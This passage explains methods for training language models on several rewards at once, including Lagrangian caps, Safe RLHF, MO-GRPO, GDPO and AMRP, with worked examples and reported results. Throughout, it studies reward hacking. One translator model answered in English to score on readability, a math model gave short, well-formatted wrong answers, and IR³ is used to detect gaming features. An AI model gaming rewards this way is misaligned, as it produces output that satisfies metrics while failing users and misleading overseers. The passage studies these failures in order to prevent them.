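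Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the evaluation score against both rewards for all their runs, fitted a smooth surface to the points, and took its highest point, which differed from the peaks for each reward separately. They set the limits at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

### From limits to weights

A training algorithm still needs a single number to maximise. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, turns each cap into a weighted term in that number. Let V0 be the average main reward, V1 the average of another reward, and T the cap on V1. The aim is to maximise V0 while keeping V1 at or below T.

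1. Subtract a charge for exceeding the cap. This gives L = V0 − μ(V1 − T), where μ is a number of at least 0 called the Lagrange multiplier.
2. For any given policy, choose the μ that makes L as low as possible. If V1 is above the cap, raising μ lowers L without limit. If V1 is at or below the cap, the lowest L is V0 itself, at μ = 0.
3. The policy with the highest L under this worst choice of μ is therefore the best policy that respects the cap.
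4. With μ held fixed, μT is a constant, so improving the policy means raising V0 − μV1. This is an ordinary weighted sum in which the capped reward has a weight of −μ.
5. With the policy held fixed, L falls fastest if μ moves in proportion to V1 − T. The rule is: new μ = old μ + η(V1 − T), or 0 if that is negative. Here η is the step size.

Training alternates between steps 4 and 5. Each capped reward has its own multiplier, which acts as a weight that adapts to the reward's cap, unlike the rules in a later section that give more weight to whichever reward lags.

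Suppose, for example, that a reward has a cap of 0.50 and currently averages 0.60. The multiplier μ starts at 0, and the step size is 2. Suppose also that the policy settles at a reward of 0.60 − 0.25μ for a given μ.

| Update | Reward before | Excess over the cap | New multiplier | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.5125 |

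The excess halves each time. The multiplier approaches 0.40 and the reward approaches its cap, without anyone having to guess 0.40 in advance.

If the reward should equal a target instead of staying below it, the multiplier can also go negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for raising the reward. KL penalties whose weight adjusts to hold the divergence at a fixed target already work much like this.

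### Results and cost

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five training methods, all based on PPO.

| Method | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | highest weighted sum, with fixed weights and a limit on KL divergence | lower evaluation score than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | both rewards on target, with fixed weights | also lower |
| All-PPO | highest weighted sum, with each reward at or below its target | rewards stayed below their targets, but the evaluation score was lower |
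| μ-PPO | smallest KL divergence, with each reward at or above its target | close second |
| ξ-PPO | smallest KL divergence, with each reward equal to its target | best by a small margin |

All-PPO, which only capped the rewards, did worse than the two methods that also required the rewards to reach a target. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the objective pushes the rewards up while the caps push them down. In the two best methods, the main objective is to keep the policy close to the original, and it moves away only as far as it must to reach the targets. With μ-PPO, one of these two methods, the intent reward drifted past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference between them.

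Minimising KL divergence could encourage the rare, extreme exploits that Kwa and colleagues describe in their proof, but it can't do so here because METEOR and the intent reward can't exceed 1.

When Moskovitz and colleagues set the targets 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those from separate runs. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights suited only the original training length.

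Finding the targets took ten runs of eight to ten hours each on one graphics processor. Finding the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT also took ten runs each, so the comparison was fair in this respect. Including the final run, each method needed about 1.4 million training steps.

A variant that needs less compute adjusts the targets within a single run. It uses Nelder-Mead, a search procedure that, for two targets, keeps three candidate pairs and repeatedly tries to replace the worst. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each new pair, which is then judged by its evaluation score. This took 256,000 steps, or about 20 hours, and achieved strong evaluation scores. Some searches found the best pair, but at least one stopped at a lower local maximum. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that the workable range of targets was small, so the first three pairs might already have included a decent one. They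 tested only one task, with two rewards and a model already old in 2024.

### Helpfulness under a cap on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used the same method to keep a language model from giving harmful answers. It based the limit on human safety labels rather than on a peak in an evaluation score. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or privacy violations. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other more often on these separate rankings (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

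The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, whose score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The aim was to maximise the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold. This threshold was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the next two.

The multiplier λ follows a slightly different rule, which uses its natural logarithm:

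new log λ = old log λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

α is the step size. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 2 points above the threshold, log λ rises from 0 to 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. If the cost is 2 points below the threshold, λ falls to 0.82. Updating log λ instead of λ keeps λ above zero. The policy then trains on (helpfulness − λ × cost)/(1 + λ), so a λ of 1 weights helpfulness and cost equally and a λ of 4 puts 80% of the weight on cost.

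The crowdworkers judged that the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, this fell to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons.

This can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new training data, and the later rounds included prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 isolates the multiplier's effect better. Low and high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but still did worse than the self-adjusting weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

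The cap applies only to cost. Nothing stops training from pushing the helpfulness reward past its own proxy point, except the usual KL penalty.

### Limits that hold only on average

A limit on average cost can still allow some very harmful answers. If nine answers cost −2 each and a tenth costs 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a threshold of 0. A stricter threshold helps but doesn't remove the problem. Nine answers at −5 and one at 10 average −3.5, which would satisfy even the threshold of −3. Dai and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of every answer, but limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer.

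Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the guarantee for Lagrangian training is also an average over training steps, while developers release one particular model. Adjusting the multiplier also makes training unstable, in their view. Their method, CS-RLHF, drops the multiplier and uses a penalty with a fixed weight:

objective = average reward − λ × max(average cost − cap, 0)

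The penalty is zero until the average cost exceeds the cap. Their theorem says that with a large enough λ, the policy that maximises this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the cap, and exceeds the cap by at most a chosen margin ε. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, a λ of R/ε is enough:

1. The best policy within the cap pays no penalty, so its objective equals its reward.
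2. The policy that maximises the objective must do at least as well after paying its own penalty. Its reward is therefore at least as high.
3. It can't gain more than R in reward over the other policy, so its penalty is at most R.
4. The penalty is λ times the excess over the cap, so the excess is at most R/λ, which is ε.

For rewards of up to 10 and a margin of 0.1, λ would be 100. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice and do not calculate R, so the theorem doesn't necessarily cover the models they train. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. CS-RLHF doesn't solve the problem of the one very harmful answer either, because its cap also applies to average cost. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that limiting the worst answer would make optimisation brittle.

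Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF to existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model responded more to alarming words than to meaning, a flaw that adjusting the weights can't correct. For example, it classed a reply as unsafe even though the reply advised calling a locksmith instead of explaining how to pick a lock. They attribute this flaw partly to training the cost model on rankings. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause the model to class the less safe of two harmless answers as unsafe.

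A fixed weight without the max is a weaker substitute. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a Lagrangian with two penalties but keeps both multipliers fixed, and states that it therefore doesn't solve a constrained problem. Developers have to tune the weights in the resulting sum by hand. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that even if developers knew the final values of the multipliers in advance, training with those values fixed might not reach the right policy. Several policies can earn the same weighted sum, and some of them may exceed the limits.

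### Oscillation

The worked example settled because the multiplier moved in small steps. With a step size of 10 instead of 2, the first update raises the multiplier from 0 to 1, and the reward falls from 0.60 to 0.35. This is so far below the cap of 0.50 that the next update returns the multiplier to 0 and the reward to 0.60. The cycle repeats forever. The average reward of 0.475 satisfies the cap, but half of the models in the cycle exceed it.

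Small steps don't always help. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example in which training changes x to raise the product xy and changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. Each round adds αy to x and subtracts αx from y, where α is the step size. The pair circles the solution, and its distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per round. With α = 0.1, a pair that starts at a distance of 1 is about 145 away after 1,000 rounds.

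They address this with an optimistic update, which first predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then uses the predicted values to calculate the real step. On the same example with the same step size, this update brings the distance below 0.01 after 1,000 rounds.

Li and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the last policy converges to the best one within the limits, so the guarantee no longer depends on an average over training. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the original policy gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. It also assumes that training can set the probability of each answer freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one. How near depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

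Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with instability more informally. They kept each multiplier within fixed bounds and reduced the momentum of its updates, because higher momentum kept the weights high for too long after a reward reached its target. They also calculated the excess from the rewards the model actually earned, because a network's estimates of future reward were unreliable early in training. These fixes may not carry over to other tasks, and a Lagrangian method collapsed in a 2026 test described in a later section.

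### Limiting the part that comes from gaming

Capping a whole reward also limits real improvement. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) aims to cap only the part of the reward that comes from gaming. Its method repairs a model already trained with reinforcement learning and doesn't need access to the original reward model.

1. Collect answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. Train a new reward model to pick out the later model's answers, so that its score captures what training encouraged.
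2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features, to write the score as a sum of contributions from these features.
3. Collect some answers that are known to game the reward. Flag every feature that adds to their score and whose average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is flagged if it adds 0.9 to the gamed answers.
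4. Add up the flagged features to get the gaming part of the reward. The rest is the clean part.

One of the four proposed ways to retrain the model with this information uses a Lagrange multiplier. This method maximises the clean part while keeping the average gaming part below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original value. If the gaming part starts at 2, the limit is between 0.2 and 0.4. The multiplier grows while the gaming part is above the limit and shrinks once it falls below.

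The tests covered over-optimisation against a proxy, needlessly long answers and excessive refusals. Beigi and colleagues report that the method identified gaming features with over 90% precision, and that retraining significantly reduced gaming while keeping the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. They also claim that the multiplier guarantees that gaming stays below the limit once training converges, but Li and colleagues show that training may not converge with ordinary updates.

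The method depends on examples of gaming that someone has already found. An unnoticed exploit may use features that count as clean, and retraining would then keep rewarding it.

### Where the limits come from

Every version of this approach needs some information about the true objective to set its limits. Safe RLHF gets it from human safety labels, and IR³ gets it from known cases of gaming. Moskovitz and colleagues used the evaluation score, which they could compute as often as needed in their experiments. They acknowledge that relying on this score is a weakness and suggest occasionally pausing training to collect ratings from people or another AI system. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt the method with a single learned reward model for their 2025 comparison, they also had to check a gold model's scores to find the proxy point.

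The number of evaluations could grow quickly with more rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 10, which has 66 coefficients for two rewards but 3,003 for five. A simpler surface would need fewer measurements, but it might misplace the peak, and errors of 10% in the targets were enough to lower the score.

Because the evaluation score has already served to choose the limits, developers also need a second held-out measure to judge the finished model.

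## Equalising the influence of each reward

Finding a target for each reward requires an evaluation score and several training runs. Developers who have neither can still keep one reward from dominating the others by using only the reward scores from training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues developed such a method in *MO-GRPO* (2025) after finding that ordinary GRPO can end up optimising only one of the rewards.

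### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

They trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scores the translation's accuracy, and the other, jReadability, scores how easy the Japanese is to read. They used GRPO to train the models on the sum of the two rewards.

One of the models, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama, learned under GRPO to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In the example Ichihara and colleagues give, it was asked to translate a sentence about technology and replied with a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The same model trained with their method wrote Japanese, which scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. Not translating therefore lowered the accuracy reward by 0.12 but raised the readability reward by 0.59.

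### Why the reward with the larger spread dominates

With K rewards, R1 to RK, GRPO standardises their sum S within each group:

advantage = (S − mean of S) / standard deviation of S

If the answers in a group differ little on one reward, that reward has little effect on which answers come out above average. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The variance of their sum is 1 + 25 = 26, so its standard deviation is 5.10. The correlations with the advantage are 1/5.10, or 0.20, and 5/5.10, or 0.98, so training follows the second reward almost exclusively.

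Their method, Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), standardises each reward before adding:

advantage = (R1 − mean of R1) / standard deviation of R1 + ... + (RK − mean of RK) / standard deviation of RK

Each part now has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of two uncorrelated parts has a standard deviation of √2, so each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For K uncorrelated rewards, the correlation is 1/√K.

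The table applies both formulas to invented scores for four translations of one sentence.

| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate and readable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| accurate but difficult | 0.7 | 0.4 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| inaccurate but very easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| inaccurate and fairly difficult | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.73 | −1.45 |

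GRPO gives the third translation the largest advantage, because readability varies over four times as much as accuracy in this group. MO-GRPO gives the first translation the largest advantage by a wide margin, but the third still gets a positive advantage, so MO-GRPO reduces the incentive to sacrifice accuracy but does not remove it.

MO-GRPO amounts to a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is 1 divided by its standard deviation, recalculated for every prompt. Developers therefore don't need to put the rewards on a common scale. If they measured readability from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the MO-GRPO advantages would stay the same, but accuracy would have almost no effect on the GRPO advantages.

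In the real data, the readability of Llama's Japanese translations varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as their accuracy, depending on the type of text. These figures compare translations of different texts, not answers within one group, but readability also had the larger standard deviation throughout a GRPO training run with another model. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a further effect, using an example in which the third of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the variance of their sum. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of that sum, so the third reward also largely determines how strongly the other two can affect training.

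### Results for Japanese and Chinese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained Qwen and Sarashina, two models about the same size as Llama. As a held-out measure, they used GPT-4o-mini to compare each translation with the original model's on both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
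| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | none | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | none | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO made Llama's translations worse than before training. With Sarashina, the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the originals even though accuracy had fallen, so a lower BLEURT score doesn't always mean training did harm overall. Qwen's two training rewards hardly moved with MO-GRPO, yet it won 88.8% of comparisons, so the judge must have responded to something that neither reward measures well. No people rated the translations.

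Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation. Doing so wasn't enough, and Llama then won 42.6% of comparisons. This makes sense, because the division rescales the whole sum without changing the balance between the rewards.

For Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues replaced jReadability with TRank, a multilingual readability score. The same exploit appeared with Llama. The share of its outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Llama's win rate was 33.2% under GRPO and 71.7% under MO-GRPO, while Qwen's was 53.9% under GRPO and 68.1% under MO-GRPO.

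They then changed the reward to include a large penalty for text in the wrong language. This reduced non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and the win rates became 71.5% and 74.0%. Most of GRPO's disadvantage with Llama had therefore come from a single exploit, which a simple language check could block. But MO-GRPO had already prevented most of the damage without anyone having to know about the exploit.

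Standardising within each group isn't essential either. The gaming also disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used these fixed values throughout training. However, fixed values require an extra pass over the data and can be wrong for other kinds of text.

The proof assumes very large groups, but MO-GRPO also worked with groups of two, four and six answers. Gaming under GRPO got worse as the groups grew. With Sarashina, increasing the group size from two answers to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. Using a larger model didn't reliably prevent the problem. GRPO slightly reduced accuracy for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but not for a Qwen model with 7 billion.

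### Noisy and conflicting rewards

A reward can also vary a lot because it is noisy. Ichihara and colleagues tested this with a multi-armed bandit, a simulated row of slot machines. Each of the 50 machines had a hidden value, and three rewards measured it with random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The researchers also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second, so the two partly conflicted. GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all, because the noise in the first dominated the advantage. MO-GRPO learned all three and found a better policy sooner.

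Equal influence still wasn't ideal here. The hidden values had a standard deviation of 1, so the first reward's correlation with them was only about 0.1, while the third reward's was above 0.99. Someone who knew this would rely almost entirely on the third reward. MO-GRPO doesn't distinguish variation caused by noise from variation in the hidden values, so it gives the least and most accurate rewards equal influence.

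When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also mean that training achieves very little. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. With Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it would disappoint developers who hoped training would produce better answers.

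### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) proposes the same remedy for a different problem, which is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups that deserve different ones. Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. The totals could be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and 1 in all three cases because it divides by the spread of the totals. (The paper uses a slightly different standard deviation and gets −0.71 and 0.71.) But an answer that earns both rewards when the other earns none should arguably get a stronger signal than one that earns a single reward.

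Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) standardises the rewards separately, as MO-GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and 1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and 2, because the better answer scores higher on both rewards.

GDPO then applies batch normalisation. It takes the summed advantages of all answers to all prompts in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Without this step, advantages grow as developers add rewards. With nine uncorrelated rewards, for example, their standard deviation would be 3 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge when they left the step out.

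Neither method resolves the tie from the first section, between a right but badly formatted answer and a wrong but well-formatted one. In that group of four, two answers are right and two are well formatted, so both rewards have the same spread. Standardising each reward separately gives advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2. The two middle answers still tie because the formula weights correctness and format equally.

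Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task:

- **Calling software tools.** With rewards for correct calls and correct format, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% and 76.3%. These are averages over five runs. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format.
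- **Mathematics.** The rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On AIME, a difficult competition, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% and 10.8% of answers.
- **Programming.** With rewards for passing tests and for short, correct answers, GDPO raised the pass rate on one benchmark from 63.2% to 65.8%. When a third reward for running without errors was added, pass rates were similar, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors.

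GDPO's gain on AIME is relative to GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8%, though 91.5% of its answers were over the length limit. GDPO made the answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas GRPO lost almost seven points. Under both methods, the model learned the easier reward first, reaching a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did.

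*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. The researchers trained models to describe images, with separate rewards for correctness, completeness and good language. In their experiments, standardising each reward separately worked better than GRPO, even though the rewards partly competed.

### Reported failures

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got very different results from GDPO. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, also with rewards for accuracy and length. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

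| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| weighted sum of the rewards | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| separate standardisation | 38.8% | 45.4% |
| separate standardisation and batch step (GDPO) | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO left both models far less accurate than before training, though almost all of their answers met the length limit. DVAO is the researchers' own method, so they had less reason to make GDPO work. But standardising the rewards separately, without the batch step, did about as well as the weighted sum, which suggests that the batch step, or how they implemented it, caused the drop in accuracy.

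*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows one way this step can enlarge updates. If the answers to a prompt all earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, which lowers the standard deviation for the whole batch. With a single reward, if only a quarter of the prompts have answers that earn different rewards, dividing by the lower standard deviation doubles the remaining advantages. This could destabilise training, and it wouldn't explain why Liu and colleagues found the step helpful.

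The success of DVAO also challenges the idea of equal influence. DVAO multiplies each standardised reward by that reward's standard deviation, which undoes the standardisation. Within a group, it ranks the answers in the same order as GRPO and changes only the size of the advantages. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations would again be 0.20 and 0.98. Jiang and colleagues regard a large variance as a sign that the model can learn from a reward. This is more plausible in their experiments, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1, than in the bandit test, where most of the variance was noise.

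*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four more failures, which occurred while training a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five terms: answer accuracy, grounding in the sources found, search cost, redundant searches and an action penalty. Verma's method is also called GDPO, but here the name stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and the method differs from NVIDIA's. Both methods standardise each reward separately, so Verma's runs are evidence about that idea but not about NVIDIA's complete method.

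None of the four versions beat an earlier run that used a single combined reward. The first failed, the second crashed, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma attributes this to the terms being correlated. A model that searches more tends to find better answers but also incur higher costs, so standardising the terms separately produces signals that partly cancel.

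The formula for MO-GRPO supports only part of this explanation. For two rewards with correlation c, each one's correlation with the advantage is √((1 + c)/2). If c is −0.8, this is only 0.32, so opposed rewards do cancel. If c is 0.8, it is 0.95, so accuracy and grounding should have reinforced each other. Another possible cause is dilution, since with five uncorrelated terms of equal influence, accuracy's correlation with the advantage would be only 0.45.

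This is weaker evidence than the *DVAO* comparison because it comes from one person's project, with few measured scores and at least one failure that was partly technical. The earlier run also rewarded good search behaviour only to the extent that the answer was correct, which may have already solved the problem. Still, the number of search steps per question could be a useful early warning for others, since in these runs it jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell.

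### Equal influence is a choice of weights

Standardising the rewards gives each one equal influence, so developers don't have to choose weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a problem when one reward, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style, or when some reward models are less reliable. They suggest multiplying each standardised reward by a weight, which GDPO also allows. Developers then have to choose weights by hand again, but the rewards are on a common scale.

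Standardisation also gives equal influence to each reward, not to each goal. Suppose developers use one accuracy score and two readability scores that always agree. After standardisation, accuracy has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, and readability 0.89. Adding the second readability score, perhaps as a cross-check, has reduced the influence of accuracy on the advantage.

Standardisation increases the influence of a low-variance reward whether or not that reward is reliable. Suppose a sound accuracy reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unreliable style reward has one of 0.05. If the two are uncorrelated, the style reward's correlation with the advantage is only 0.10 under GRPO, so its errors do little harm. MO-GRPO raises that correlation to 0.71. In the translation experiment, the exploitable reward happened to vary more, so equalising reduced its influence. If the accuracy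 score had varied more instead, the same method would have strengthened the exploit.

Small differences can also become large within a single group. If three answers score 0.70 for style and the fourth scores 0.71, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7 on that reward. This is the same advantage that the only correct answer in a group of four gets for correctness.

Standardising each reward separately also doesn't account for how easy each one is to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) report that MO-GRPO's accuracy collapsed when they paired correctness with an easy reward for brevity. A later section examines this failure.

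## Shifting weight to the reward that lags

Standardising each reward controls its influence within a group of answers, but doesn't account for how well the model already does on it. A model that keeps to a length limit in 94% of its answers and solves 9% of its problems mostly needs practice at solving problems. Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) tracks the average of each reward during training and shifts weight to those that lag. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) proposed AMRP to fix a failure they observed with equal weights.

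### A rising total and falling accuracy

They used GRPO, with groups of eight answers, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model earned three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer, with nothing else around them.
- Length is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

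With equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, an average of about 0.94 each by step 40. The model had switched to giving mostly short, tidy, wrong answers.

The length reward didn't require such short answers, since a 2,800-token answer still received it in full. But a long solution may hit the limit before the model closes the answer block, in which case it gets none of the three rewards. A quick guess in the right format reliably gets two of them, which probably explains why training favored it.

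Recovering from this state is hard because GRPO learns about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every answer had the same chance of being right, the share of groups with no right answer would be 9% at an accuracy of 0.258 and 47% at 0.090.

### How AMRP sets the weights

AMRP recalculates the weights after each training step. With the settings for mathematics, it works as follows:

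1. Update the running mean of each reward, using 90% of the old mean and 10% of the latest batch's average. Update a running variance in the same way, and take its root to get the standard deviation.
2. Calculate the shortfall signal, which is large if a reward's mean is below the average of all the means: S = softplus(5 × (average of all means − own mean)).
3. Calculate the volatility signal, which is large if a reward still varies a lot relative to its mean: V = 1 + standard deviation / mean.
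4. Calculate the progress signal, which is large if the running mean is falling and small if it is rising: P = softplus(−5 × latest change in the mean).
5. Multiply the three signals for each reward, then scale the products so that the weights average 1.

The function softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. Its value is always positive, so every signal is positive and no reward loses its weight entirely.

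The table shows the first two signals applied to the means at step 40. The values in the volatility row are calculated as if every reward were 0 or 1, which is nearly true of the length reward.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Distance below the average of 0.657 | 0.567 | −0.283 | −0.283 |
| Shortfall signal | 2.89 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Weight from shortfall alone | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
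| Volatility signal | 4.18 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Weight from shortfall and volatility | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, a correct answer of acceptable length but in the wrong format scores 2, the same as a wrong answer of acceptable length in the right format. With weights based on shortfall alone, the correct answer scores 2.8 and the wrong one 0.4. Even a correct answer that fails on both length and format scores 2.6.

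For a reward that is either 0 or 1 with mean p, volatility (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is √((1 − p)/p). This falls as p rises, so volatility is a second measure of shortfall. Progress has little effect in this example. It is 0.69 when the reward isn't changing, 0.74 if the running mean falls by 0.02 in one step, and 0.64 if the mean rises by 0.02.

The new weights help only in groups that contain a right answer. If all eight answers are wrong, cutting the format and length weights to 0.2 each changes nothing, because GRPO's rescaling of the rewards cancels the cut.

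### Two simpler rules

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with two rules from an earlier method, Dynamic Reward Balancing Optimization (*DRBO*). Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed both rules to stop a model's weakest measure from holding it back.

The inverse rule makes a reward's weight proportional to 1/(average reward + 1), apart from a bonus for measures that training has sampled less often. Without the bonus, the means in the table give weights of 1.41, 0.79 and 0.79. A wrong answer that meets both other requirements then scores 1.59, which still beats the 1.41 for a correct answer that meets neither. Like AMRP, the rule shifts weight to the reward that lags, but much less strongly.

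The delta rule gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved faster, which is the opposite of what AMRP's progress signal does. It is also very sensitive. With Chen and colleagues' settings, and ignoring the bonus, a reward whose average has risen by 0.01 more than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight.

Chen and colleagues got modest results in their own experiments. For answers with citations, the average scores under both rules were within about 1.5 points of those under equal weights, and sometimes lower. The inverse rule did better on eight online shopping tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 48.3 on these before training, 45.9 after training with equal weights, 51.6 with the inverse rule and 48.3 with the delta rule.

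### Results in mathematics

Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of competition-style problems: MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The table gives Qwen3-4B's averages over the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
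| inverse rule | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| delta rule | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only AMRP improved accuracy. It is puzzling that the delta rule came second, because the format and length rewards rose fastest during the collapse, so the rule should have given them even more weight.

AMRP ranks below every other kind of training in the last column, which Yuan and colleagues call the overall score, because that score weights the three criteria equally. The reward used the same equal weights when the model learned to give tidy wrong answers. A model that games this sum in training will also score well on it in the test.

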